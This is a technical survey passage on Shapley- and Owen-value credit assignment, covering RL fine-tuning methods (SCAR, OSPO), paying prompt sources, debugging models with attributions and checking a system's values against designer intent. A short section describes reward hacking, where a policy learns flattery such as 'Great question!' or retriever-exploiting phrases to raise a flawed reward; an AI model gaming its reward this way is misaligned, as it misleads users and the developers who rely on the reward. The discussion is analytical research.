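Splitting the credit equally among the parts of a text produced about a third of SCAR's gain on film reviews and almost none of it on summaries, and it made the helpful answers worse. So it seems to matter which parts get the credit.

Other language models, acting as judges, chose SCAR's summaries over those from a model trained with a single final reward in 61.2% of comparisons, and over ABC's in 60.3%. For helpful answers, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%. These improvements look more modest than the gains in reward, but they are better evidence of quality because the judges did not supply the training reward.

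Using phrases instead of tokens cut the time for 1,000 training steps on summaries from 48 GPU hours to 7, with similar rewards in a single run of each. This comparison changes the size of the players and doesn't test whether a grammatical tree assigns credit better than some other tree.

### Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization

Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, apply the idea to GRPO. Their main task is product search. A language model rewrites a shopper's vague query, a retriever ranks products by their similarity to the new query, and the reward is higher when the right products are near the top. Their method, OSPO, works as follows:

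1. Sample eight responses to a prompt, score each one and calculate its GRPO advantage $\hat A$.
2. Split each response into $N$ segments, which are phrases for search queries and sentences for longer texts.
3. Score contiguous coalitions, meaning runs of neighbouring segments, up to a maximum length. For product search, each run goes to the retriever as a query of its own.
4. Credit segment $j$ with its average marginal contribution to the runs it can extend. This credit, $\phi_j$, is the plain average of $v(Q \cup \{j\}) - v(Q)$, where $Q$ is in turn the empty coalition and each run that stays contiguous when $j$ joins it.
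5. Transfer the segment credits to their tokens, and divide by the total so that the token credits $\tilde\phi_t$ add up to 1.
6. Give each token the advantage $A_t = T\,\tilde\phi_t\,\hat A$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, and update the model as GRPO does.

Multiplying by $T$ keeps the average token advantage equal to $\hat A$, so long responses don't get weaker updates than short ones. Nath and colleagues also test a version that replaces the credits with their ranks and one that limits extreme advantages. These extremes can arise in step 5 when positive and negative credits nearly cancel, as when credits of 0.5 and −0.4 become 5 and −4.

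Despite the name, the formula in step 4 is not the Owen value. It uses no partition, and the credits need not add up to the reward. For the boots query, it gives 0.4 to "hiking boots" and 0.2 to each waterproofing term, a total of 0.8 for a query that scored 0.6. If the shopper writes "hiking boots, waterproof, Gore-Tex lining" instead, the worths stay the same but the credits become 0.4, 0.2 and 0. "Gore-Tex lining" is no longer next to "hiking boots", so the formula never adds it to "hiking boots" alone. Dividing by the total in step 5 corrects the sum, but the credits still depend on word order.

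Nath and colleagues say that OSPO preserves the optimal policy, but they prove only that the average token advantage stays the same. This is a much weaker result. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are "boots waterproof", which scores 0.6, and half are "boots stylish", which scores 0.3. Alone, "boots" scores 0.3 and the other words score 0. If each word is one token, the advantages are:

| Response | GRPO, both words | OSPO, "boots" | OSPO, second word |
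|---|---|---|---|
| boots waterproof | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| boots stylish | −1 | −2 | 0 |

On average, OSPO lowers the probability of "boots", which earned most of the reward in both responses. It also leaves the probability of "stylish" unchanged, while GRPO lowers it. The problem is in step 6, where multiplying by a negative advantage gives the largest penalty to the most useful part of a below-average response. More accurate credit would not help, because with only two segments, step 4 already gives the Shapley and Owen values.

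### How well OSPO worked

Nath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on two search datasets. One contains real Amazon shopping queries (ESCI), and the other uses purchase histories from the clothing retailer H&M, with queries that another language model wrote. They measured performance with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant products move up the ranking. The baselines include supervised fine-tuning on good examples and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

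| Model | Amazon | H&M |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.398 | 0.373 |
| 7B, DPO | 0.431 | 0.396 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.418 | 0.379 |
| 7B, OSPO | 0.522 | 0.436 |
| 1.5B, without this training | 0.439 | 0.348 |
| 72B, without this training | 0.543 | 0.357 |

OSPO's score is 25% higher than GRPO's on the Amazon queries and 15% higher on H&M. But GRPO is a weak baseline here. On the Amazon queries, the 7B model trained with GRPO did worse than an untrained model about a fifth of its size, and on H&M its test scores collapsed partway through training. The table omits the untrained 7B model, so it is hard to tell how much OSPO improved on it.

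A comparison on smaller models is more convincing because Nath and colleagues started all the methods from the same fine-tuned model and included PPO, which learns its own estimate of how well a partial response will turn out. On H&M, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.385 with GRPO, 0.403 with PPO and 0.422 with OSPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.307, 0.333 and 0.361, respectively.

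The margins of error for these scores come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The tests of coalition length suggest that they could vary a lot. With maximum lengths of 8, 12 and 16 segments, OSPO scored 0.782, 0.595 and 0.764 on a small sample of Amazon queries during training, even though these settings should produce almost the same credits because few responses have more than 8 segments. On H&M, OSPO evaluated about 39, 40 and 41 coalitions per response with these settings, and the Amazon responses are generally shorter.

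Another test replaced neighbouring segments with arbitrary subsets, and the score fell to 0.113. Nath and colleagues conclude that contiguity is essential. However, this run sampled at most 16 coalitions per response, while the best contiguous run allowed up to 96, so the test doesn't separate the effect of contiguity from the effect of fewer samples.

To check that OSPO's credits are valid, Nath and colleagues compared them with how well each phrase retrieves the right product when used alone as the query. Across 1,312 phrases, the rank correlation was 0.289 for OSPO. It was 0.078 for attention weights and about the same for a measure of how distinctive each phrase's words are. Nath and colleagues describe OSPO's correlation as 3.3 times stronger, although 0.289 divided by 0.078 is 3.7.

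This is weak evidence of validity, because OSPO calculates a phrase's credit by averaging terms that include the phrase's score on its own, which is its marginal contribution to the empty coalition. Some correlation is therefore built in, and a method that used only these scores would have a correlation of 1. A more independent test would remove each phrase from the full query and measure how much the score drops.

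The reported time for calculating credits may also be misleading. Nath and colleagues give it as 160 milliseconds per response, or 5.8% of the 2,749 milliseconds needed for generation, but they also report that OSPO took about 1.6 times as long to train as GRPO. One possible explanation is that the generation time covers all eight responses to a prompt, as its label suggests. Calculating credits for all eight would then take 1,280 milliseconds, or 47% of the generation time. The finished model isn't affected because it doesn't calculate credits when it answers a query.

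### Scoring fragments

Both methods need meaningful scores for incomplete text. A reward model is trained on complete responses, so its score for a sentence full of gaps may be a poor measure of the remaining words. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation of SCAR. They mention that a coalition's worth could instead be the average score of responses in which the language model has filled in the missing parts. The reward model would then score only complete responses, but the language model would have to generate several for each coalition.

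Some graders check only the final answer to a mathematics problem, so the last line earns full marks on its own. Every step of reasoning is then a null player, and distributing the reward achieves nothing because all the credit goes to the last line.

Nath and colleagues argue that search avoids the problem because retrievers learn from short queries. The Amazon queries average about 3.8 words, so a single phrase is a normal input. But they also apply OSPO to summaries of shoppers' preferences, where a reward model trained on complete summaries scores runs of sentences. An automated judge preferred OSPO's summaries in 49.1% of comparisons and GRPO's in 42.5%, a much smaller advantage than in search.

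Misjudging the reward of even a few coalitions can change the credit a lot. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) gives an example, shown here with 32 sources. The true reward is 1 whenever the first 16 sources are all present. The estimated reward is also 1 whenever the last 16 are all present. (The printed formula has "and" where the stated result requires "or".) The two rewards disagree on only about one coalition in 65,000. But under the true reward, each of the first 16 sources has a Shapley value of 1/16 and the others have 0. Under the estimate, all 32 get 1/32, so half the credit moves to sources that deserve none. The Owen value has the same error if each half forms a group.

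### Exact credit for a flawed reward

Suppose a reward model gives extra points to any response that opens with "Great question!". A correct attribution gives those points to the opening words. GRPO spreads the credit over the whole response, but SCAR rewards the flattery as soon as the model writes it, so the model may learn the habit faster. The axioms can't prevent this because they use only the worths of coalitions, which don't show whether a response deserved its points.

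Nath and colleagues suggest that OSPO makes such exploitation less likely, because GRPO can't separate useful segments from exploitative ones. On H&M, GRPO reached a higher training reward than OSPO (0.760 against 0.698) but did worse on new queries. In a separate test on film reviews, GRPO learned to write almost nothing, while OSPO kept improving. OSPO was more stable in these runs, but a phrase that exploits the retriever raises the retriever's score just as a useful phrase does, so OSPO gives both positive credit.

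Evaluating the trained models with a different retriever is a more direct test, because a trick that works on one retriever may not work on another. On the Amazon queries, OSPO still scored higher than GRPO, at 0.394 against 0.301. An appendix gives 0.369 and 0.226 for what appears to be the same test. On H&M, OSPO scored 0.190 and GRPO 0.184, both below the untrained 1.5B model's 0.216. So some of what the model learned with OSPO carried over to another retriever on Amazon, but there is little sign of this on H&M.

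### Paying the sources in a prompt

Harris and colleagues consider a different use for credit, paying the people whose work appears in a prompt. For example, when a language model answers a question from several web pages, the pages' publishers might share the revenue. The players are the sources, and a coalition's worth is the reward the answer would have earned if the model had used only the sources in that coalition.

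They prefer a rule called the least core to the Shapley value. If the total reward is 1 and source $i$ receives $u_i$, a payment is in the core when every coalition receives at least its own worth. Often no payment achieves this, so the least core allows the smallest shortfall $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\sum_{i \in S} u_i \geq v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

For instance, if any two of three pages are enough for a correct answer, every pair is worth 1, but no way of dividing a total credit of 1 among the pages gives every pair that much. Giving each page 1/3 leaves each pair short by 1/3, and any other division leaves some pair further short. If several divisions are equally good, Harris and colleagues choose the most even one.

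Now suppose a correct answer needs page A and either B or C, which contain the same fact. This is the credit game once more:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Owen, with B and C grouped | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Least core | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B could produce the answer without C, but together they receive only 5/6 of the credit under the Shapley value and 3/4 under the Owen value. If the parts were players dividing a payoff, A and B might do better by making their own deal, and so might A and C. Only giving all the credit to A removes the incentive for both pairs.

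Giving B and C nothing makes sense if publishers can withdraw their pages, since neither has any bargaining power while the other is available. But it explains the answer poorly, because it gives no credit to a fact the answer needed. It also penalizes the original publisher for being copied. If B were the only page with the fact, the least core would give A and B half each, but once somebody copies B's page as C, B gets nothing. With B and C grouped, the Owen value still gives B a quarter, although the copier gets a quarter too.

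The least core has a constraint for every coalition, so finding it exactly is impractical with many sources. Harris and colleagues start with the constraints for a few coalitions, find the best division of credit under them, and search for a coalition whose constraint that division violates. They then add that constraint and repeat. They tested this on questions with 10 or 32 documents each, using Gemini 3 Flash both to answer from a subset of the documents and to grade the answer.

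On the larger problems from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, the method took about 2,200 model calls, compared with 8,192 for an earlier sampling method, and assigned credit about as well. But among randomly chosen coalitions (sets of documents), the shortfall in credit reached about 0.64 at the 99th percentile, so a set that was enough to answer the question could receive only about a third of the credit. Using the language model to suggest which coalitions to check reduced the median number of calls to between 64 and 145, but some of these versions gave no credit to as many as 47% of the documents labelled as sufficient on their own.

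## Finding faults in a model with attributions

Accurate credit for a flawed reward does harm in training, but it can help someone who is looking for faults, because credit in an unexpected place is a clue. Getting from the clue to a repaired model takes several steps:

1. Collect decisions that are wrong or suspect. Include some correct ones, since a model can be right for a bad reason.
2. Attribute each decision to groups of inputs, using the same mask and comparable groups throughout.
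3. Look inside any group that gets much more or less credit than expected.
4. Form a hypothesis about the cause, such as a pattern in the training data.
5. Test the hypothesis by changing the input or the training data and running the model again.
6. Repair the model, then repeat both the test and the attributions on new cases.

Grouping saves work because an analyst can compare a few totals across hundreds of decisions and examine single inputs only where a total looks odd. But the attributions only suggest what to test. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk mostly critical of attribution methods, Kim (2023) still sees a use for them in generating hypotheses when little is at stake.

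### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier sorts photographs into waterbirds (positive scores) and landbirds (negative scores). It wrongly gives a photograph of a woodpecker in front of a lake a score of 5. An analyst divides the photograph into the bird, the water and the reeds, and groups the water and reeds as background. She masks a region by painting it grey, and an entirely grey photograph scores 0.

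| Visible regions | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| bird | −2 | −6 |
| water | 9 | 1 |
| reeds | 5 | 0 |
| bird and water | 5 | −5 |
| bird and reeds | 1 | −6 |
| water and reeds | 9 | 1 |
| all three | 5 | −5 |

Before the repair, the background adds 9 points without the bird and 7 with it, so its credit is 8. The Owen values are:

| Credit | Before repair | After repair |
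|---|---|---|
| Bird | −3 | −6 |
| Background | 8 | 1 |
| – water | 6 | 1 |
| – reeds | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | −5 |

The bird lowers the score, as it should, but the background raises it by more. The analyst suspects that the model has learned to associate water with waterbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds are near water, compared with 5% of the landbirds.

To test her suspicion, she takes 100 landbirds that the model classifies correctly in woodland and pastes them onto pictures of lakes. The model now labels 70 of them as waterbirds. Pasting the same birds onto other woodland changes only 3 labels, so the pasting itself is not the cause.

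She then adds training photographs until both kinds of bird appear equally often on water and on land, and retrains the model. The background's credit for the woodpecker falls from 8 to 1. When she moves 100 new landbirds to lakes, only 6 labels change. Accuracy on ordinary photographs might drop slightly, because water was a useful clue in most of them.

A different grouping could have hidden part of the problem. If the software had grouped the reeds with the bird, the group's total would have been −1.5, which looks unremarkable for a landbird even though the reeds would still have added 2 points.

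An analyst who already suspects a particular cue can check it without attributions. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. Suppose a classifier of film reviews seems to treat the word "popcorn" as a sign of praise. The method counts how often the classifier labels non-positive reviews containing the word as positive. If this error is significantly more common than in reviews without the word, a second test uses altered texts to check whether the word itself makes the difference. The first test takes little effort because it uses existing data.

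Repairs don't always require new photographs. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features shared by examples of different classes that the model puts in the same class, such as landbirds and waterbirds that it all labels as waterbirds. It then retrains the model's final classifier to rely less on those features. Another approach penalises the model during training when attributions give credit to irrelevant regions. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tests such methods on datasets with planted shortcuts, including images of skin lesions. After such a repair, lower background credit is weak evidence of success, because the training directly targeted it. Testing the model on birds moved to new backgrounds is a more independent check. Developers can also build models that receive misleading attributions, so a reassuring attribution does not rule out a fault.

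### Faults planted on purpose

With a real model, nobody has a complete list of faults to compare the attributions with. Researchers therefore plant a known fault and see whether the attributions reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on image classifiers with four kinds of fault:

| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
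| Backgrounds that match the labels | Most methods credited the background |
| Wrong labels on 10% of training images | Attributions looked much the same with right and wrong labels |
| Network layers reset to random values | Several methods gave nearly the same picture as before |
| Images unlike the training data | Attributions often looked normal |

To create the background fault, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared each method's attributions with a mask that gives all the credit to the background, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 0.58. Most other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.1.

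On a second mask, every method scored at least 0.78. But this mask used each method's own attributions for the background without the animal, so it partly compared the method with itself. The two methods that scored below 0.1 on the first mask scored 0.89 and 0.98 on this one. The first comparison is therefore better evidence, and it supports the weaker claim that most of the methods pointed to the background.

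The failure on wrong labels is easier to understand, because an attribution shows which pixels affected the score, and a dog's face can affect it whether the training label was "dog" or "bird". The similarity between the attributions for the two versions of the model was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

The methods that failed to detect the reset layers change how signals pass backwards through the network. The Owen value avoids this failure because its credits add up to the model's actual change in output, so damage that alters this change must also alter at least some of the credits. The study did not test Owen values, though, so its results for the other faults apply to them only as far as the reasons behind those results do.

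Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and attributions from one of three gradient-based methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. A normal model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods. A model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3, and some testers still recommended it. The testers rejected models with the other faults more firmly, but mainly because they saw wrong predictions. Looking for wrong predictions works worst when a model relies on a shortcut, which is also when attributions would be most useful, because shortcuts often produce correct predictions.

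### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An analyst who suspects that a model relies on the background knows where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the analyst has no such suspicion. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and made a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background indicate a particular class.

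They confirmed the fault by adding the signal to images the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of those images to the class the signal indicated. A model counted as normal only if less than 10% of the images moved for each of the three signals.

For the hospital tag, they measured how closely each model's attributions matched a mask that gives the tag all the credit. All the images contained the tag. These are the results for the dog photographs:

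| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The attributions highlighted the tag in the faulty model, but also in the normal model, which didn't rely on it. With plain gradients, they even matched the tag more closely in the normal model. The gap between the models was wider for the hand X-rays, where guided backpropagation scored 0.81 and 0.61. An analyst who sees credit on a tag should therefore test the model with and without the tag before concluding that the model relies on it.

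If the images the analyst examines have no tag, the attributions cannot highlight one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the attributions of faulty and normal models on such images and concluded that the methods would not alert anyone to the tag. The attributions did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an analyst usually has no normal model for comparison and wouldn't know that the difference came from a missing tag.

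An Owen value with a suitable mask might do better in this situation. Suppose the tag adds 10 points to a class score and appears in a fifth of the images used to fill masked regions. With independent draws, the corner where the tag would be gets −2 points in an image without one, because that corner adds 2 points on average across those images. With a baseline that has no tag, the corner gets 0. The negative credit would be a clue, though a faint one if the tag is rare.

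All the attribution methods struggled with the blurred background. Blur has no location separate from the background, so even a perfect division of the score among pixels could show only that the background mattered. To find the blur, an analyst would have to think of it first, then treat it as a separate player and measure the score with and without it.

A further study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some learned in advance which signals might be a problem. Their median recommendations for faulty models, again from 1 to 5, were:

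| Information shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad attributions | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how far a model's output depends on a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". Only participants who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty models. The explanations made unwarned participants more cautious by a statistically significant amount, but their median rating of 3 meant they were undecided.

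*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. Even if a statistical measure can separate the explanations of faulty and normal models, people still have to notice the difference and interpret it correctly.

### More recent tests

Early experiments mostly compared a model with a strong shortcut to one with none. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies the strength of the shortcut. It trains small networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog pictures. Seventeen versions of the training data range from no patches to a patch on every dog picture. The paper then adds the patch to pictures of ships and checks where the most important 10% of pixels are. The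 share of these pixels inside the patch grows as the patch becomes more common in training. But the patch is small, visible and in a fixed place, so this is close to the easiest case in the earlier studies.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) is closer to grouped attribution because it assigns credit to whole concepts instead of pixels. It uses 26 concepts for photographs of faces (CelebA) and 103 for everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff). To test the method, it trains models with a planted shortcut at four rates. As a model relies more on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and the real concepts should get less credit. The correlation between accuracy on clean images and the average size of the concepts' credit was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes.

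This suggests that a general decline in concept-level credit can indicate a shortcut that isn't on the list of concepts, but it doesn't identify the shortcut. Detecting the decline also requires models with different amounts of the fault, while a developer usually has only one model and would not know what level of credit to expect.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a way to find where a suspected shortcut appears in images. In the bird example, the analyst could train a second classifier to tell lakes from woodland, then rank each image's regions by the credit they receive in each model. If the two rankings agree closely, the bird classifier may be using the scenery. The analyst must already suspect the scenery but doesn't need to mark it in any image. Owen totals for regions would suit this comparison if each image is divided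 into the same regions for both models. Agreement still wouldn't prove the shortcut, because two models can use the same region in different ways.

Faults are easier to find with attributions in these experiments than in real debugging, because the researchers know that a fault exists and choose faults that dominate the model's decisions. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) already warned that such evaluations might not carry over to real use.

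### Attributing the error instead of the output

So far, the worth of a coalition has been a model's output. It can also be the model's loss, which measures how wrong the output is. An input then gets a positive attribution if it increases the loss and a negative one if it reduces the loss.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used attributions to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures over four years, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and simulated its deployment on the other three. Two thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13.

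The error did not visibly change the model's average loss, because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. But the part of the loss attributed to room 6 changed from negative to positive at the moment of the swap, which means that this feature had been improving the predictions and now made them worse.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why the loss can reveal a fault that the output hides. Suppose every procedure in room 6 takes 180 minutes and every procedure in room 13 takes 60. The model uses only the recorded room, and predicts 120 minutes if the room is unknown. The loss is the squared error. For a procedure recorded in room 6:

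| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Actual duration | 180 | 60 |
| Prediction | 180 | 180 |
| Room's credit for the prediction | +60 | +60 |
| Loss without the room | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Loss with the room | 0 | 14,400 |
| Room's credit for the loss | −3,600 | +10,800 |

The output attribution cannot change, because the model receives the same entry and makes the same prediction. The loss, however, also depends on the actual duration, which no longer fits the entry. If the two rooms account for 1% of procedures, the swap adds only 144 to the average loss, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Lundberg and colleagues compared their loss attributions with the total loss, not with output attributions, so the case against output attributions is based on this reasoning rather than their experiment.

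Their method also found two problems that nobody had planted. A spike in the error attributed to general anaesthesia led them to a broken link in one hospital's records, which had left the anaesthesia field blank. The second problem was a feature marking a heart procedure, which gradually went from helping the model's predictions to harming them. The hospital had introduced new catheters and changed its staffing, which made the procedure faster than the model predicted. The attributions identified the features, but the researchers had to investigate at the hospital to find the causes.

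Few people can follow 2,185 charts. Grouping would reduce that number, but it could also hide a small fault. Suppose knowing the room lowers the loss by 1,000 on average in all the other rooms. A single group for all the rooms would then have an average credit of −1,026 before the swap and −882 after it, even though the credit for rooms 6 and 13 changes sign. Someone monitoring the group would need to check the individual rooms after even a modest change.

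Loss attribution might also help find wrong labels, which the output attributions in the 2020 tests failed to reveal. If a picture of a dog is labelled "bird", the parts that suggest a dog increase the loss. This would fail if the model had memorised the wrong label, because the loss would then be low.

The loss is not a sum over the trees in a model, so the analyst can't explain each tree separately and add the results. Lundberg and colleagues had to develop a different algorithm, which masks features with independent draws. Computing the loss also requires the correct answers. A hospital learns within hours how long a procedure took, but a lender may wait years to find out whether an applicant repays a loan.

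Loss attributions can also make a shortcut look like a good feature. In the bird example, waterbirds usually appear with water, so using the water lowers the model's average loss on photographs from the same source. Output attributions are better for finding a model's reliance on water, while loss attributions are better for finding inputs that have started to cause mistakes.

### Locating the cause of a change

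Sometimes the first sign of a fault is a change in an overall figure, such as a drop in a model's accuracy since last month. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides such a change among the numbers that produce the figure. The players are these numbers. Those in a coalition take their new values, and the rest keep their old ones. A coalition's worth is the resulting change in the overall figure, so the Shapley values add up exactly to the total change.

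Their example is the share of requests that succeed at two data centres:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Centre 2 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Both | 50 of 70 (71.4%) | 100 of 150 (66.7%) |

(The printed table gives 95% for centre 1 in the second period, but 45 of 50 is 90%.) Both centres improved, but the overall rate fell by 4.8 percentage points. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

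Each centre is a group with two members, its success rate and its number of requests. Centre 1 gets 5.2 points and centre 2 gets −10.0. Within centre 2, the better success rate gets 2.4 points and the extra requests get −12.4. The overall rate fell because much more of the traffic went to the weaker centre. An engineer who looked only at the group totals might have tried to repair centre 2, even though its success rate had improved.

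Zhou, Jiang and colleagues use successes and requests as the players instead of rates and requests. With ordinary Shapley values, this creates impossible combinations, such as 95 successes out of 70 requests when centre 2's new successes are paired with its old requests. For ratios, they recommend the Aumann–Shapley value, which is the same calculation as integrated gradients. It avoids this problem by moving all the numbers from old to new together. But it gives centre 2's successes 42.9 points and its requests −52.4, which are hard to interpret until an analyst adds them together.

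A model's accuracy is the same kind of ratio, with correct answers in place of successful requests. If developers test an old and a new version on the same cases, they can explain a drop in accuracy without game theory, because each type of case contributes its change in correct answers divided by the total number of cases. The game-theoretic method becomes useful when the mix of cases also changes, as it often does after deployment.

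Even then, whoever gets the largest share of a change isn't always at fault. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues also analyse data on graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, in which the admission rate was 30.4% for women and 44.5% for men. Department A gets the largest share of the gap, 6.8 of 14.2 percentage points, although it admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones. Far fewer women than men had applied there. The researchers warn against treating such a division as a causal explanation.

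They also tested the method on 135 real faults at an online video service, where experienced operators had identified the causes. They replaced the attribution step in five existing diagnostic systems and measured the results by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed causes and false alarms. The highest score among the five systems rose from 0.40 to 0.51. One system improved the most, from 0.04 to 0.37, while the system that had originally scored highest improved only from 0.40 to 0.42 at best. At these scores, engineers would still need to check a suspected cause before repairing anything.

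## Comparing a system's values with its designers' intent

A model can work exactly as its training data taught it and still weigh something its designers never wanted it to weigh. A hospital's model might rank emergency patients quickly and consistently, for example, while favouring those with private insurance. The considerations that a system's decisions in fact favour are its values, and Owen values look like a natural way to compare them with the designers' intent. The argument runs as follows:

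1. The system's decisions respond to considerations that an analyst can identify, such as how ill a patient is.
2. The analyst can put the inputs that express each consideration into a group.
3. The group's Owen total measures how much the consideration influenced a decision.
4. The designers can say how much influence each consideration should have.
5. Therefore, if the actual and intended influence differ over many decisions, the system's values probably differ from what the designers intended.

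No published study appears to have tested the whole argument. The closest proposal is Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which uses Shapley values to check whether a deployed model treats social groups alike. Other researchers have tested individual steps, sometimes without using attributions.

### A triage example

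A hypothetical model scores emergency patients, and staff see those with the highest scores first. It adds 30 points for severe symptoms and 20 for abnormal vital signs, such as very low blood pressure. It also adds 12 points if a patient has both severe symptoms and private insurance, although the designers wanted insurance to have no influence.

An analyst puts symptoms and vital signs in a group for clinical need. The insurance group contains private cover and the plan's deductible, which is the amount a patient pays before the insurer pays anything. The mask is a baseline patient with mild symptoms, normal vital signs and no insurance. For an insured patient with severe symptoms and abnormal vital signs, the game between groups is:

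| Known groups | Points above baseline |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| clinical need | 50 |
| insurance | 0 |
| both | 62 |

Clinical need adds 50 points if included first and 62 if included second, so its Owen total is the average, 56. Insurance adds 0 points if included first and 12 if included second, so its total is 6. Without the insurance bonus, the totals would have been 50 for clinical need and 0 for insurance.

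The 6 points for insurance show a mismatch with the designers' intent but understate it, because an uninsured patient with the same symptoms scores 50, which is 12 points lower. The Owen value splits this 12-point bonus equally between severe symptoms and insurance because a patient needs both to get it. Clinical need therefore also seems to count for more than the designers intended, even though they would not object to how the model treats symptoms and vital signs alone.

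The uninsured patient's own attribution shows no gap, because her insurance entries match the baseline and get 0. An analyst who investigated only her long wait would conclude that the model ignores insurance.

Filling in masked inputs from the hospital's data would give her a negative credit for insurance, but it makes averages misleading. Suppose half the patients have severe symptoms, half have private insurance, and the two are independent. Among patients with severe symptoms, insurance then gets 4.5 points for the insured and −4.5 for the uninsured. Among those with mild symptoms, it gets 1.5 and −1.5. The average over all patients is 0, as the designers intended, even though insurance gets a nonzero credit for every patient.

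This cancellation is unavoidable with conditional draws. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) proves this for agents that learn from rewards. Whatever the agent's policy, every feature's credit for an action averages 0 over the situations the agent encounters, because each coalition's worth has the same average and so joining a coalition adds nothing on average. The same reasoning applies to Owen values. To find a persistent gap, the analyst has to average the credits' absolute values, which gives 3 points here, or compare insured patients with uninsured ones.

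Group totals can also hide a mismatch within a single decision. Suppose a different model adds 5 points for private cover and subtracts 5 for a high deductible. For a patient with both, the insurance total is 0 and the model seems to pass. But the two Owen values are 5 and −5, and the same patient with a low deductible would score 5 points more. The total would be reassuring only if every private plan had a high deductible, because insurance would then never change anyone's place in the queue. So when a consideration should have no influence, the analyst needs to check each feature in its group as well as the total.

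### Equal credits and different policies

Checking every feature's attribution still tests a model only on cases like those on record. Suppose two models score patients on clinical need alone, except that one adds 20 points for private insurance when the ward is full. The ward is never full in the hospital's records. If the mask also takes its replacement values from these records, every masked case has free beds too, so each coalition has the same worth under both models. The models' attributions are then identical for every recorded patient, under any partition and any division rule.

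On the first night the ward fills up, one model gives an insured patient with severe symptoms and abnormal vital signs 50 points, and the other gives the same patient 70. If the analyst treats the state of the ward as a separate group, the attributions for that night show the difference as 10 points for insurance and 10 for the full ward. The analyst could have found the difference earlier by testing the models on an invented patient who arrives at a full ward, but only if they already suspected that a full ward might matter.

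Two systems can also act alike but get different credits. Beechey and colleagues describe a self-driving car at a junction where the sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. One version follows the arrow and turns at random if it can't see one. Another can use either the arrow or the distance, because it associates 10 miles with turning right. Both always turn right when the whole sign is visible. In the first version, the arrow gets a credit of 0.5 for the right turn and the distance gets 0. In the second, each gets 0.25.

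Conditional draws, which Beechey and colleagues recommend, do not distinguish these versions. The car's route has only two signs, one showing right and 10 miles and the other showing left and 2 miles. The distance alone identifies the sign, so it gets 0.25 even in the version that never uses it. If the designers had wanted the car to ignore distance, the comparison would wrongly flag a car that does so.

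### Influence and goals

Even an accurate measure of influence does not show what the system's goal is. Giving priority to patients with low blood pressure could serve the goal of saving lives or of shortening hospital stays, since early treatment may do both. The two goals would lead to different decisions about a patient whose treatment would save her life but require months in hospital.

Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL, divides credit separately for three things that analysts often confuse: an agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), its outcomes (the total reward it can expect) and predictions of those outcomes. To measure a coalition's worth for outcomes, the framework lets the agent act on partial information in the current situation and on full information everywhere else.

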